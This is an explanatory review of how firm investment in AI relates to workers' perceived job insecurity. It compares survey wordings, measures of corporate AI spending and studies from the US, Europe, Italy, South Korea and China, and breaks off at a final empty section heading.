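# Firm investment in AI and workers' fear of losing their jobs

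## What is perceived job insecurity, and what counts as a firm investing in AI?

Perceived job insecurity is a worker's expectation or worry that their current job will end against their will. Psychologists have studied it since the 1980s, mostly in connection with downsizing, reorganisation and temporary contracts. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer possible cause, as companies now buy or build software that drafts text, writes code and answers customers. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that 41% of the 23,717 American employees surveyed by the polling company Gallup in February 2026 said their organisation had brought AI into its practices.

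Employees of such a company may come to expect job loss even if it never dismisses anyone. To find out whether they do, researchers need to measure several things that are easy to confuse: what the company spends on AI, how much its employees use AI themselves, how much of their occupation's work AI could do, and what they expect to happen to their jobs.

### The estimate and the worry

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of job insecurity. In *Job Insecurity and the Changing Workplace*, Lee, Huang and Ashford (2018) counted 11 different measures in the 130 studies they reviewed. Much of the work starts from Greenhalgh and Rosenblatt's 1984 definition, a sense of being powerless to keep a job that is under threat. Job insecurity concerns a person's current job with their current employer, not their whole career. Because it is a perception, two colleagues who face the same facts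 can report quite different levels of it.

Lee and colleagues distinguish cognitive job insecurity, which is how likely workers think they are to lose their jobs, from affective job insecurity, which is how anxious they are about it. In a study of Italian workers, *The reassuring effect of firms' technological innovations on workers' job insecurity*, Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2021) treat some perceived risk as necessary but not sufficient for fear. A person with sought-after skills may think dismissal likely and not mind much, while someone who would be ruined by losing their job may dread it even if they think it improbable. Some evidence supports the distinction. Lee and colleagues cite work from 2010 in which employees on insecure contracts rated job loss as more likely, but less severe, than employees on secure contracts did.

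Studies often combine workers' estimates of how likely they are to lose their jobs with how much they worry about it. The most common scale in the studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed has two questions on each. If the combined score rises after a company invests in AI, researchers can't tell from it whether employees think job loss has become more likely or worry more about the same odds. Some scales also cover threats to valued parts of a job, such as pay, location or the chance to develop. AI could plausibly take away a job's interesting tasks without eliminating the job, but fearing that is different from fearing job loss.

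Realised job loss, or displacement, is the involuntary end of a job on a particular date, while job insecurity is felt by people who are still employed. Insecurity can be the harder of the two to live with. Lee and colleagues describe a 1995 field experiment in which workers who were unsure whether they would keep their jobs reported lower well-being than colleagues who already knew they were being dismissed and could at least start looking for other work.

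### How surveys put the question

Four question wordings recur in surveys of perceived job insecurity, and they differ in substance. In its *Survey of Consumer Expectations*, an ongoing survey of American households, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asks people for the probability that they will lose their job. It first explains that 2 or 5 percent may mean "almost no chance" and 47 or 52 percent a "pretty even chance". The bank asks this question only of people who work for someone else, and it asks separately about leaving voluntarily. Caselli and colleagues used an agreement scale and a confidence rating from the 2018 wave of an Italian public survey of about 45,000 people. In 2017, Gallup asked American workers explicitly about technology.

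| What the worker rates | Answers | Period | Is technology the stated cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "percent chance that you will lose" the current or main job | 0 to 100 | 12 months | No |
| "I am afraid to lose my job" | 1 (totally disagree) to 7 (totally agree) | None given | No |
| Confidence "in your ability to keep your job" | 0 (very insecure) to 6 | 12 months | No |
| How likely it is that new technology, automation, AI or robots will eliminate the job | Very, somewhat, not too or not at all likely | 5 years or 20 years | Yes |

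A percentage has the advantage that it can be checked against actual job losses. If a thousand workers give an average of 14%, about 140 of them should lose their jobs within the year; if only 30 do, the group overestimated its risk. A 5 out of 7 on the fear item doesn't correspond to any rate of job loss, though it comes closer to what a worried person feels. Caselli and colleagues use the confidence rating to measure workers' estimates of their risk. This is reasonable, but a high score means security, so an analyst has to reverse it before comparing it with the other measures. A question about one's *ability* to keep a job probably also picks up some general self-assurance.

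Gallup's question leaves out job loss from causes other than technology, but it includes cases where a company abolishes a post and moves its holder elsewhere. A worker who expects the employer to go bankrupt next month could truthfully tell Gallup that technology is not at all likely to eliminate the job, yet give the New York Fed a figure of 90%. Answers also vary with the period asked about. In 2017, Gallup asked one random half of its sample about the next five years and the other half about the next 20, and 13% and 26% respectively thought elimination at least somewhat likely. Gallup gets a different figure again when it asks about worry. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, whereas 18% in Kemp's Gallup survey seven months earlier thought elimination likely within five years.

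### What a company puts into AI

Firm AI investment is the money, staff or equipment that an organisation commits to AI. AI adoption is the use of AI in the work itself, which can begin months or years after the investment. Researchers can rarely observe either directly, so they infer both from indirect evidence.

Payments are the most direct evidence of a firm's investment in AI. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and invoices, to track what businesses paid the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The two developers' combined share of these firms' spending rose from zero in late 2021 to 2.85% by the third quarter of 2025. Stevens left out Google, Meta and Microsoft because payments for their AI products are hard to identify, so a company that gets its AI through a Microsoft subscription would be recorded as spending nothing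 on AI. The figure also excludes the cost of running models in-house and the salaries of the engineers who do it. The sample covers only Ramp customers that were already paying for online freelancers before ChatGPT was released.

Staff records show some of the AI investment that payment records miss. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) measures investment by American firms from workers' résumés and job postings, on the assumption that a firm that employs many AI-skilled people, or is trying to hire them, is investing in AI. This works well for firms that build their own systems but badly for firms that buy a finished assistant for all their staff and never hire a specialist, which may be a very common kind of investment since the arrival of generative AI.

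A third approach relies on what managers tell investors. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, searched 340,361 earnings calls, the quarterly conversations between listed companies and financial analysts. A keyword filter picked out sentences about AI, and a language model then judged whether the company was deploying, piloting or investing in AI or just talking about it. Launching a customer-service bot counts, for example, but saying that "AI is top of mind for everyone today" does not. The model's judgements matched the researchers' hand labels for 87.2% of 500 sentences. A firm becomes an adopter after two AI-positive quarters in a row and stays one from then on.

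Rice and Guerrini warn that disclosure is not adoption, but two other limits matter more for studying workers' fear. Their classifier treats investing and deploying as the same thing, so it misses any lag between them. Also, much of the AI in these calls is something the company sells. In 2015, about 80% of the AI-positive calls concerned customer-facing products. By the end of 2025, the largest group, 46%, covered both products and internal uses, and about 20% covered internal uses alone. A retailer that adds an AI search box to its website and one that automates its back office would both count as adopters, but only the second has given its office staff an obvious reason to worry.

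The simplest method is to ask companies whether they use AI, but the answers depend heavily on who asks and how. *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, published by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports that 62% of surveyed companies in Germany had at least one AI application in regular operation in 2025. The digital association Bitkom got 36% in Germany the same year from 604 companies with 20 or more employees, according to Euro Security's *German Bitkom* (2025). This method also doesn't measure how extensively a company uses AI, so one chatbot in the marketing department counts for as much as a complete reorganisation.

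Researchers can also ask employees whether their organisation invests in AI, or have them rate how much it does. Caselli and colleagues asked a yes/no question about whether the firm had introduced any kind of technology in the previous two years, which is much broader than AI. Employees do not see budgets, and some will not know about systems that run out of their sight. This matters less when studying fear, because people can only react to investment they notice. A bigger problem arises when the same person reports both AI investment and job insecurity in one sitting. Someone who is already anxious may be quicker to notice AI, and the two ratings will then rise together even if the company has spent nothing new.

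### Exposure is a property of occupations

Some studies have no information about the employer at all and use an occupational exposure score instead. To build one, researchers start from a list of the tasks that make up each occupation, judge for each task whether AI could do it, and add up the results:

E = (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here e is 1 if AI could do the task and 0 if it could not, and w is the weight of the task in the job. An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, 8 of which AI could do, scores 0.4. The methods differ mainly in how they determine e. Stevens's summary of the literature includes methods that match the text of patents to task descriptions, methods that link AI capabilities to the human abilities an occupation requires, and more recent ones that use GPT-4. An early and famous study classified 47% of American employment as at high risk of computerisation.

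That figure measures what machines might be able to do, not whether any employer has bought them. Every bookkeeper in the country gets the same score, whether their firm has automated its accounts or still keeps them in a spreadsheet. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, joined such a score to Gallup's worker surveys and found more fear of displacement in the more exposed occupations, but also noted that two workers with similar exposure can differ in how concerned they are. Stevens uses "exposed" differently, to describe the share of a firm's spending that went to online freelancers in 2022 rather than a score based on task lists.

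### Use without investment

The clearest evidence that workers' use of AI is separate from employers' investment in it comes from Germany. For the DiWaBe 2.0 survey, four research institutes approached 98,049 employees between July and December 2024, completed 9,835 interviews, and weighted them to match the national workforce. Arntz, Baum and colleagues (2026), in *Low Barriers, High Stakes*, report that 64% of employees used AI tools at work at least occasionally and about 20% used them often or always. But only around a third of the users said their employer had introduced their main tool. The rest had found it themselves, in some cases perhaps without their employer's knowledge.

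A third of 64% is about 21% of all employees. Arntz and colleagues note that surveys from around the same time found that between 10% and 27% of German firms used AI. The match is only weak evidence, because one figure is a share of employees and the others are shares of firms, but it suggests that the firm surveys and the worker survey are each roughly right about what they measure. Employer-led AI probably reaches more than 21% of employees, because the interviewers asked only about each person's main tool, and someone who relies on a private ChatGPT account may also use a system that the employer installed.

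Among people whose employer had introduced their main AI tool, 45% used AI often or always, compared with 23% of those who had picked their own. The first group also reported more training and more supervision by AI. According to *Employees Use AI*, a summary from ZEW, one of the institutes, just under a third of employees without formal qualifications used AI at all, compared with almost 80% of those with a degree or an advanced vocational qualification. Comparing AI users with non-users therefore largely means comparing more educated workers with less educated ones, and it reveals little about what employers have done.

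### From spending to dismissal

The steps run from spending to deployment, use by workers, changed expectations, a change in hiring, and finally dismissal. Real cases won't always follow this order. In Germany, most use began without an employer's decision. Expectations can change on the day of an announcement, before any tool arrives. A company can also shrink its staff by leaving vacancies unfilled, without dismissing anyone, so that the people who lose out are applicants. A fall in a firm's employment growth, the kind of outcome Rice and Guerrini measure, is therefore not by itself evidence of layoffs.

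No single study observes all of these steps. Stevens had data on payments but not on what employees thought. Arntz and colleagues observed whether workers used a tool and whether their employer had introduced it, but they analysed training, supervision and productivity, not fear of job loss. Gallup asks employees about their own use, their employer's adoption and their expectations, but relies on their reports for what happened to staffing. Caselli and colleagues could compare workplace innovation with insecurity, but they put the insecurity questions only to people who were in work at the time, so they missed anyone the new technology had already pushed out of the firm. This survivor bias will tend to make technology look more reassuring than it was. Avoiding it would take repeated interviews with the same workers, including those who leave, along with the employer's AI bills and payroll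 records.

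## How many workers expect to lose their job to AI, and why do surveys disagree?

A survey that interviews each worker once can show how common the fear of losing a job to AI is, but not how an employer's spending on AI affects workers' expectations. Recent estimates for the United States range from about one worker in ten to more than one in four. Most of that gap probably comes from how pollsters word the question and count the answers.

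### Gallup's annual question

The high estimate comes from a telephone poll that Gallup runs every August. Between 3 and 24 August 2026, Gallup (2026) interviewed a random sample of 1,200 American adults, of whom 507 had a full-time or part-time job. Saad reported that 27% of workers feared technology would make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. The question about technology is one of several on a list. In the questionnaire that Gallup (2023) published for an earlier round, interviewers read out six possible misfortunes, including a layoff, a pay cut and the company moving jobs overseas, and asked workers whether they were "worried or not worried" about each one happening to them "in the near future".

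In 2017, when Gallup first included the technology item, 13% of workers were worried. The share stayed between 15% and 17% until 2021, rose to 22% in August 2023, the first August after ChatGPT's release, and was 20% in 2025. The 2017 wording was "obsolete or unnecessary", which probably drew in a few more people than "obsolete" alone, so the rise since then may be slightly larger than it looks. The jump since 2025 is less certain. The latest poll covered 507 workers, so its margin of error is up to six points, and if the 2025 poll was about the same size, the margin on the change between the two is about seven. The doubling since 2017 is far too large to be sampling error.

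Almost all of the increase since 2021 has come from graduates. Gallup found that 8% of graduates were worried in 2021 and 20% in 2023, while the share among workers without a degree stayed at about 24%. In 2026 the shares were 29% and 25%, according to Astro Awani's *Lebih suku pekerja AS bimbang hilang pekerjaan akibat kemajuan teknologi* (2026), a Malaysian news report on the poll. Each group contains only a few hundred people, so the four-point gap in 2026 may be sampling error, but the 21-point rise among graduates is large enough to be meaningful. That rise is more consistent with worry about technology that writes, codes and summarises than with worry about robots or self-service tills. In 2026, more than a third of workers aged 18 to 44 were worried, up eight points in a year, compared with one in five of those aged 45 and over.

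The age pattern is the same in Europe, but the education pattern is different. The Next Web (2026) reports that in a spring 2026 European Commission survey of 18 member states, younger, poorer and less-educated people were the most afraid of being displaced by AI.

In Gallup's much larger workplace survey, the share of workers who thought technology was likely to eliminate their job within five years rose from 15% in 2025 to 18% in February 2026, according to LatestLY's *AI adoption in American workplaces increases amid growing concerns over job displacement* (2026). This rise was smaller than the one in the worry question and started from a lower base.

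### The Boston Fed's module

*Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Bracha, Hagler and Tang, 2026) found that 5% of workers were concerned about losing their job to AI in December 2024 and just over 10% in December 2025. The later figure is less than half of Gallup's 27%. The researchers, economists working with the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, added questions to the New York Fed's Survey of Consumer Expectations, an online survey of a nationally representative panel of about 1,300 household heads. Respondents rated the statement "I am worried that I will lose my job due to AI" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much), and the researchers counted a 4 or a 5 as concern.

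The New York Fed replaces its panel members after about a year, so the two waves mostly reached different people. The doubling shows a change across the workforce, but it doesn't show how many individuals changed their minds. Surveying only household heads may also lower the figure a little. This usually leaves out young workers who live with their parents, and younger workers are more worried in Gallup's poll.

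Bracha and colleagues also built a broader measure that adds workers who feared lower wages, and those who were considering other work and did not think they could adapt to AI. That group grew from about 11% to 18%.

Concern rose in nearly every industry, age group and level of education, but unevenly. In 2025 it was highest in consumer services (23%), leisure services (21%) and services to firms (15%), which also had the largest increases. It was 2% in educational services and 3% in trade, manufacturing and transportation. No respondents with a doctorate or professional degree expressed concern in 2024, but a year later 14% of doctorate holders and more than 11% of professional degree holders did. A panel of 1,300 can't include many people with doctorates, so a few worried respondents could account for the 14%. Still, the increase is consistent with Gallup's finding about graduates, which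 comes from a separate telephone sample.

### One's own job and everyone else's

In the December 2025 wave, 10% of workers feared for their own job, while 60% expected AI to bring layoffs or a smaller workforce in their industry. Both answers could be right, because an industry that cut 5% of its jobs would have layoffs even though 95% of its workers stayed.

That arithmetic can reconcile the two figures, but people may not have reasoned that way. In trade, manufacturing and transportation, 65% of workers expected cuts in their industry and only 3% were worried about their own job. Some of them have presumably concluded that AI can't do their own tasks. Others may assume that the cuts will affect somebody else, as people do with many risks. Expecting layoffs also didn't rule out expecting new jobs. In services to firms and in leisure services, two of the industries where workers were most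 worried, more than half thought that AI would create new positions, as did 37% in consumer services.

Polls about the whole economy produce even higher numbers. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71% of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) reports that six in ten British people thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it creates. Such polls include retired people and students, who have no job to lose. They measure views about the economy rather than job insecurity, though those views may influence how workers react when their employer buys AI.

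### Surveys outside the United States

The payroll company ADP surveyed more than 39,000 workers in 36 countries in late summer 2025, and only 22% strongly agreed that their job was safe from elimination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Workers around the world are scared*, attributes this to AI, but the statement that workers rated does not mention AI. Someone could reject it because their employer is failing or their contract is ending. The other 78% are not all afraid, since they include people who agreed, but not strongly, that their job was safe.

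Workers' confidence in their job security rose with rank in the ADP survey, from 18% among staff who manage nobody to 35% among top executives. It ranged from 5% in Japan to 38% in Nigeria, with the United States at 28%. Japanese jobs are unlikely to be the least secure of the 36 countries surveyed. Respondents in Japan tend to avoid the ends of agreement scales, a familiar problem in international surveys, and counting only "strongly agree" exaggerates its effect. Another ADP question did name AI, and 20% of workers aged 18 to 26 strongly agreed that it would affect their job positively in the next year, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Young people were also more fearful in Gallup's American poll, so both hope and fear about AI may be stronger among people with most of their career ahead of them.

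The European Central Bank's Consumer Expectations Survey, a regular official survey in 11 euro area countries, provides better evidence for Europe. About 19,000 adults took part in April 2026. Workers put their chance of losing their job within three months at 8.8% on average, up from 8.2% in January, according to The Brussels Times' *Rising inflation perceptions clash with falling long-term expectations in euro area* (2026). Banque de France's *ECB Consumer Expectations Survey results* (2026) gives the October 2025 figure as 8.5%, so the average barely changed in half a year.

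In the same survey programme, the share of workers who used AI in their job rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026 (Cyprus Mail, *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study*, 2026). This is some evidence against the idea that the spread of AI use quickly makes everyone expect dismissal. It isn't strong evidence, because a worker who expects to lose their job to AI in four years has no reason to change an answer about the next three months. When the ECB asked about new technologies such as AI over five years, most workers gave neutral or favourable answers, and about 41% expected a positive effect on their productivity or job opportunities.

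### Where the cut-off falls

The gap between Gallup's 27% and the Boston Fed's 10% looks less puzzling beside a poll that measured degrees of concern. Verasight polled 1,000 American adults from 22 December 2025 to 5 January 2026, just after the Boston Fed's second wave, and asked how concerned they were, if at all, about AI taking their job in 2026. In Verasight's *About one in four Americans worry AI could take their job* (2026), 7% were very concerned, 16% somewhat concerned and 49% not concerned at all, while 28% did not work.

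The headline 23% is a share of all adults. Among workers alone, the share is 32%, and counting only workers who are very concerned lowers it to about 10%. All three percentages come from the same survey responses, and they cover the whole range between the Boston Fed's and Gallup's figures.

Gallup makes a mildly worried worker choose between "worried" and "not worried". On the Boston Fed's scale, that person can pick a 2 or a 3, which the researchers count as unconcerned. I expect this difference alone to explain much of the gap, but Gallup's broader term, "technology", and the eight months between the surveys must explain some of it too.

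| Survey | What the worker rates | Cause named | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, August 2026 | Worried or not that the job will become obsolete in the near future | Technology | 27% worried |
| Gallup's workplace survey, February 2026, from LatestLY | Likelihood that the job will go within five years | Technology | 18% likely |
| Bracha and colleagues, December 2025 | Worry about losing the job, from 1 to 5 | AI | Just over 10% chose 4 or 5 |
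| Verasight, December 2025 to January 2026 | Concern about losing the job in 2026 | AI | 23% of adults, about 32% of workers, at least somewhat concerned |
| ADP, late summer 2025, from Lichtenberg | Agreement that the job is safe from elimination | None | 22% strongly agreed |
| European Central Bank, April 2026, from The Brussels Times | Chance of losing the job within three months | None | 8.8% on average |

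### Naming a cause and setting a period

Workers can report more worry when a question names technology than when it asks about layoffs in general. In Gallup's 2023 poll, 22% of workers worried that technology would make their job obsolete, and 20% worried about being laid off for any reason. Among graduates the figures were 20% and 14%. If these were estimates of risk, the layoff figure should normally be higher, because layoffs have many causes besides technology. Some workers may expect to be retrained or transferred if their job became obsolete. Mentioning technology also probably brings to mind a danger they would not have thought of otherwise.

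When a survey asks about job loss without naming a cause, the answers mostly follow the economy. The share of American workers worried about a layoff rose from 15% in August 2008 to 31% a year later, during the financial crisis. It reached 27% in the first summer of the pandemic and fell back to 18% by 2021. A firm could have automated half of its back office in any of those years without visibly changing these figures.

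Surveys also disagree because they ask about different periods. In 2017, twice as many workers told Gallup that their job was likely to be eliminated when the question covered 20 years instead of five. The European average of 8.8% is for three months. If every worker faced that risk in each quarter, the chance of losing the job within a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.088)⁴, or about 31%, which few economists would accept as a forecast. The yearly figure is lower if the risk is concentrated among a minority of workers, such as those on short contracts, but many respondents probably also give a small round number whatever period the question mentions.

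### An average probability is not a share of workers

Surveys that ask workers for their percentage chance of losing their job usually publish the mean answer, which readers easily mistake for the share of workers who expect to lose their job. Suppose ten workers estimate their chance of job loss over the next year. Five say 2%, three say 20%, one says 50% and one says 80%. The answers add up to 200, so the mean is 20%, and the two highest answers account for 130 of those 200 points. Yet only one worker in ten thinks job loss is more likely than not, and half think there is almost no danger.

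So a mean that correctly predicts two job losses is still a poor guide to how many of the ten workers are frightened. It also can't show who reacted to a change at work. Suppose the employer announces an AI project and the mean rises from 20% to 25%. All ten workers may have raised their estimates by five points, or the one who said 50% may now be certain of losing their job while the other nine haven't changed their minds. Only the individual answers would show which effect the announcement had.

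### Why vendors' polls run higher

Companies that sell recruitment, training or software publish many of the most alarming figures about AI and work, and they have little reason to define the problem narrowly. The staffing firm Randstad surveyed 27,000 workers, and four in five believed that AI would affect their daily tasks, according to FBC News' *Young workers most worried about AI affecting jobs, Randstad survey shows* (2026). That figure would include an accountant who looks forward to no longer typing invoices. Broad wording of this kind is the main reason such figures are high, and counting "somewhat" answers together with "very" answers raises them further.

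Sampling may push results in the same direction. Many commercial polls draw on people who have volunteered to answer questionnaires online, whereas Gallup dials random telephone numbers. The volunteers probably use AI more than the average worker, and Makridis found that frequent users are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear that their job will be eliminated. Weighting the sample by age or education only partly corrects for this. Random samples are less prone to this bias, but they are expensive and therefore often small. Gallup's 507 workers are too few to divide by industry, let alone by how much each employer has spent on AI.

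## Are workers more afraid for their jobs in firms that invest in AI?

Studies that ask employees about their own firm have had mixed results. South Korean employees who reported more AI investment by their organisation felt less secure in their jobs, while Italian employees whose firms had recently introduced new technology felt more secure. The researchers worked in different years, and they defined technology and asked about insecurity differently. Later surveys, most of them small, have variously found more fear, less fear or almost no relationship.

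### Opposite results from South Korea and Italy

Jeong and Jeong (2025), in *Organizational AI investment and its ripple effects*, surveyed 486 employees in a range of South Korean industries, asking about AI investment first and its supposed effects some time later. Employees who reported more AI investment later reported more job insecurity, and the more insecure employees had more conflict with coworkers and between work and family. The link between investment and insecurity was weaker in organisations with good general personnel practices, which were not designed with AI in mind.

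All the data came from employees, so "investment" here means what staff believed their organisation was putting into AI, which may differ from its accounts. The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size or the wording of the questions, so readers can compare only the direction with other results. The journal's reference number suggests that Jeong and Jeong submitted the paper in June 2024, so the employees probably answered in the first half of that year or earlier, a little before the publication date implies.

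Caselli, Fracasso and colleagues (2023), in *Technological Innovations and Workers' Job Insecurity*, found the opposite in Italy. They reused the 2018 survey from their earlier paper, keeping the 13,837 respondents who had a job and whose firms they had data on. Of these, 29% said their firm had introduced a major technological innovation in the previous two years. The study measured job insecurity by respondents' confidence in keeping their job over the next 12 months, reversed so that 0 meant most secure and 6 least secure. The average was 1.18, so most people felt fairly safe whether or not their firm had introduced new technology.

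The researchers used an ordered logit, a type of regression for answers that have an order but no fixed distance between the steps. It estimates how a characteristic shifts the odds of giving an answer above any chosen point on the scale. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25. The coefficient for new technology was −0.373, and taking its exponential turns it into a ratio of odds:

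e^(−0.373) ≈ 0.69

The odds of a more insecure answer were about 31% lower in firms that had introduced new technology than in firms that had not, with a plausible range of roughly 24% to 37% based on the standard error. The share of insecure workers differs by proportionally less than the odds. If 20% of employees in firms without new technology placed themselves above some level of insecurity, the model implies that about 15% would do so in otherwise similar firms with it. If 50% did so in firms without it, about 41% would in firms with it.

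To compare otherwise similar workers, Caselli and colleagues held constant the worker's age, sex, education and personality, the type of contract, how routine the job was, and the firm's size, region, industry and union presence. Controlling for personality is unusual and useful, because some people tend to worry whatever their circumstances.

The data provide little evidence about AI itself. Respondents reported innovations from about 2016 to 2018, years before ChatGPT, and the question covered any major technology, so a warehouse that bought new scanners would have counted the same as a bank that bought a credit-scoring model.

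### When new technology reassured Italian workers less

The average hides considerable differences depending on what came with the technology, which the survey also asked about. The table below gives Caselli and colleagues' coefficients and the change in odds that each implies, always compared with workers whose firms had introduced nothing.

| What came with the new technology | Coefficient | Odds of a more insecure answer |
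|---|---|---|
| Training in the technology | −0.434 | 35% lower |
| No such training | −0.230 | 21% lower |
| Tasks became simpler | −0.420 | 34% lower |
| Tasks did not become simpler | −0.253 | 22% lower |
| Checking one's work became more precise | −0.453 | 36% lower |
| Checking did not become more precise | −0.174 | 16% lower |
| Work became less intense | −0.584 | 44% lower |
| Intensity stayed the same | −0.352 | 30% lower |
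| Work became more intense | −0.267 | 23% lower |
| No labour-saving automation | −0.416 | 34% lower |
| Labour-saving automation | −0.239 | 21% lower |
| Labour-saving automation, no known dismissals | −0.310 | 27% lower |
| Labour-saving automation with dismissals | +0.295 | 34% higher, not statistically significant |

Nearly three quarters of the workers in innovating firms had received training in the new technology. They felt more secure than those who had not, though the gap between the two coefficients is only about two standard errors. Untrained workers in these firms still felt more secure than workers in firms that had introduced no new technology, so training can't be the whole reason for the lower insecurity.

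The link between simpler tasks and less fear is surprising, because jobs made up of simple tasks are usually easier to automate. Caselli and colleagues suggest that people feel safer when they can judge and correct their own performance, and that more intense work makes them fear mistakes. This may not carry over to generative AI. A translator who now corrects a machine's drafts also has simpler tasks, but has seen the machine do most of the job.

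Workers in the labour-saving group had employers who introduced robots or automated machines explicitly to do what people had done before. Even they felt somewhat safer than workers in firms that had introduced nothing, except for those who knew of colleagues who had lost their jobs to the machines. The coefficient for those workers is +0.295 with a standard error of 0.202, so the data are compatible with anything from 10% lower odds of insecurity to twice the odds. Only 6.8% of the sample, about 940 people, reported labour-saving automation, and those who also knew of dismissals must have been a small part of that group.

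The comparison within the automating firms is much clearer. Caselli and colleagues found a statistically significant difference of 0.605 between the coefficients for automation with and without known dismissals, so the odds of a more insecure answer were about 83% higher among workers who knew of dismissals. Workers seem to have been judging their employer's intentions as much as the machines, since it is otherwise hard to see why labour-saving technology would reassure people in general but frighten those who had watched others lose their jobs to it.

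In the earlier paper from the same survey, Caselli and colleagues found that process innovation, a change in how a firm produces, was associated with lower insecurity, but product innovation, a change in what it sells, was not. Measures of AI investment that count AI products and internal uses together, such as Rice and Guerrini's, would not show such a difference.

### Small surveys that name AI

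Researchers in China have since asked employees specifically about AI. Their samples are small, and their results conflict.

Mao and Zhou (2026), in *The double-edged mechanism of organizational AI adoption on employee creativity*, surveyed 400 employees twice, one month apart. Employees first rated statements such as "My company has been involved in the adoption of AI technology", and a month later rated their fear of being replaced. The standardised coefficient was 0.373, so employees who rated their firm's adoption one standard deviation higher reported, on average, 0.373 standard deviations more fear. The match with the Italian figure is a coincidence, because the Italian coefficient is a change in log odds.

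Adoption was also associated with greater confidence in using AI (0.355), about as strongly as with fear. It seems to have made employees feel both more capable and more worried. The link between adoption and fear was weaker where immediate managers shared decisions and gave staff autonomy (a coefficient of 0.172, compared with 0.544 where they did not). This resembles the Korean result on personnel practices.

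This fear differs slightly from job insecurity, however. An employee could agree with one of Mao and Zhou's statements, "I am afraid that an AI technique may replace humans", while feeling safe in their own job. *The effects of generative AI usage on employee knowledge behavior* cites another study, Kim and Kim's three-round survey of 402 Korean employees, as support for a link between AI and job insecurity itself.

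Another Chinese study, *The forgotten middle* (Liu and Ye, 2026), matched 392 employees of 45 online retailers with their supervisors. It found that more AI use went with more job insecurity, with a standardised coefficient of 0.416. The supervisors rated only the employees' performance, so the measures of both AI use and insecurity come from the employees' own answers. The questions on AI were about the employee's own use ("I use AI-powered tools to support my daily work tasks"), so the study doesn't measure what the firms invested.

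Its correlations also contradict one another. Liu and Ye report a correlation of 0.51 between AI use and insecurity, and one of −0.71 between insecurity and self-efficacy, a person's confidence in dealing with difficulties. If heavy users are more insecure and insecure people are much less confident, heavy users can't also be markedly more confident. Those two figures limit the correlation between AI use and self-efficacy to 0.24 at most, but Liu and Ye report 0.60. The figures for job performance have the same problem, with a reported correlation of 0.49 when the maximum possible is about 0.32.

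The study's figures would all be consistent if the link between AI use and insecurity were negative. The researchers reversed the scoring of some insecurity questions, a step where it is easy to get a sign wrong, though the error may lie elsewhere. Until someone checks the original data, the study is poor evidence for an effect in either direction.

### Too little AI or too much

Fu and Zhang (2026), in *The impact of artificial intelligence application on employees' job insecurity*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They analysed 411 questionnaires collected in at least eight Chinese provinces in August and September 2025. Insecurity fell as employees' ratings of AI at their firm rose, then began to rise again at high ratings. If this U-shaped pattern holds, studies would find that more AI goes with less fear among firms that have a little of it, but with more fear among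 firms that have a lot.

Their equation for the slope is

k = −0.106 + 0.170x

where x is the employee's rating of AI at work, in standard deviations from the average. The slope is zero at x = 0.624, and this is the turning point. The average rating was 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, with a standard deviation of 0.69, so the turning point is at a rating of about 4.0.

That leaves little room for insecurity to rise after the turning point. Fu and Zhang checked the slope at x = 3, but the highest possible rating is only two standard deviations above the average. The equation predicts that insecurity rises by about 0.16 standard deviations from the turning point to that maximum. It predicts a fall almost four times as large from two standard deviations below the average to the turning point. So the data mostly show that employees who rated their firm's AI highly felt more secure, with a slight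 rise in insecurity at the highest ratings.

The upturn weakened when Fu and Zhang added employees' ratings of their leaders to the model. The coefficient for the curve fell from 0.085 to 0.040 and was no longer statistically significant. Employees' backgrounds alone explained 4.0% of the variation in job insecurity, and adding AI raised this to 6.9%.

The questions may also have measured more than AI investment and fear of job loss. The AI scale included a statement about whether "intelligent devices" did the reasoning and decision-making in the respondent's own work, alongside statements about the company's equipment. A firm could invest heavily in AI without such devices doing this for most of its staff. The insecurity scale covered anxiety over losing the job, but also whether the organisation would demand stronger abilities in future, so an ambitious employee who expects more demanding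 work would look insecure on it.

### A large European survey finds almost nothing

The relationship was much weaker in a much larger sample. In *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, Khan, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) analysed the European Commission's face-to-face interviews with 8,065 employees in all 27 European Union countries, carried out in April and May 2024. Employees with more exposure to AI at work saw it as slightly less of a threat (standardised coefficient −0.037). Exposure, digital skills and employer-provided training together explained 0.2% of the variation in perceived threat.

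Even that small relationship disappeared when Khan and colleagues accounted for people in the same country tending to answer alike. Training, which went with more security in Italy, had an association of −0.028 with perceived threat, and this also disappeared after the same correction.

The result weakens the other studies less than it appears to, because Khan and colleagues measured both exposure and threat differently. They measured exposure by how often digital technologies, including AI, hired staff, allocated tasks, set schedules, monitored workers, assessed their performance or enforced safety rules. A law firm that had bought AI research software for every lawyer could score close to zero. The threat questions covered jobs in general, such as whether robots and AI "steal people's jobs", and the effect of AI on communication between colleagues, but not the fear of losing one's own job.

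Khan and colleagues also dropped about 4,200 of the 13,883 respondents who were in work because they had a missing answer to at least one of the 16 questions the analysis needed. This would have excluded people who did not know whether software allocated their shifts, so the analysis may underrepresent workplaces where workers don't notice the AI in use.

Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about the small surveys. Opinions on whether AI destroys jobs seem to come mostly from outside the workplace, perhaps from the news or friends. If so, studies that measure fear with general statements about AI replacing humans are partly measuring those opinions.

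### What employees write about AI in reviews

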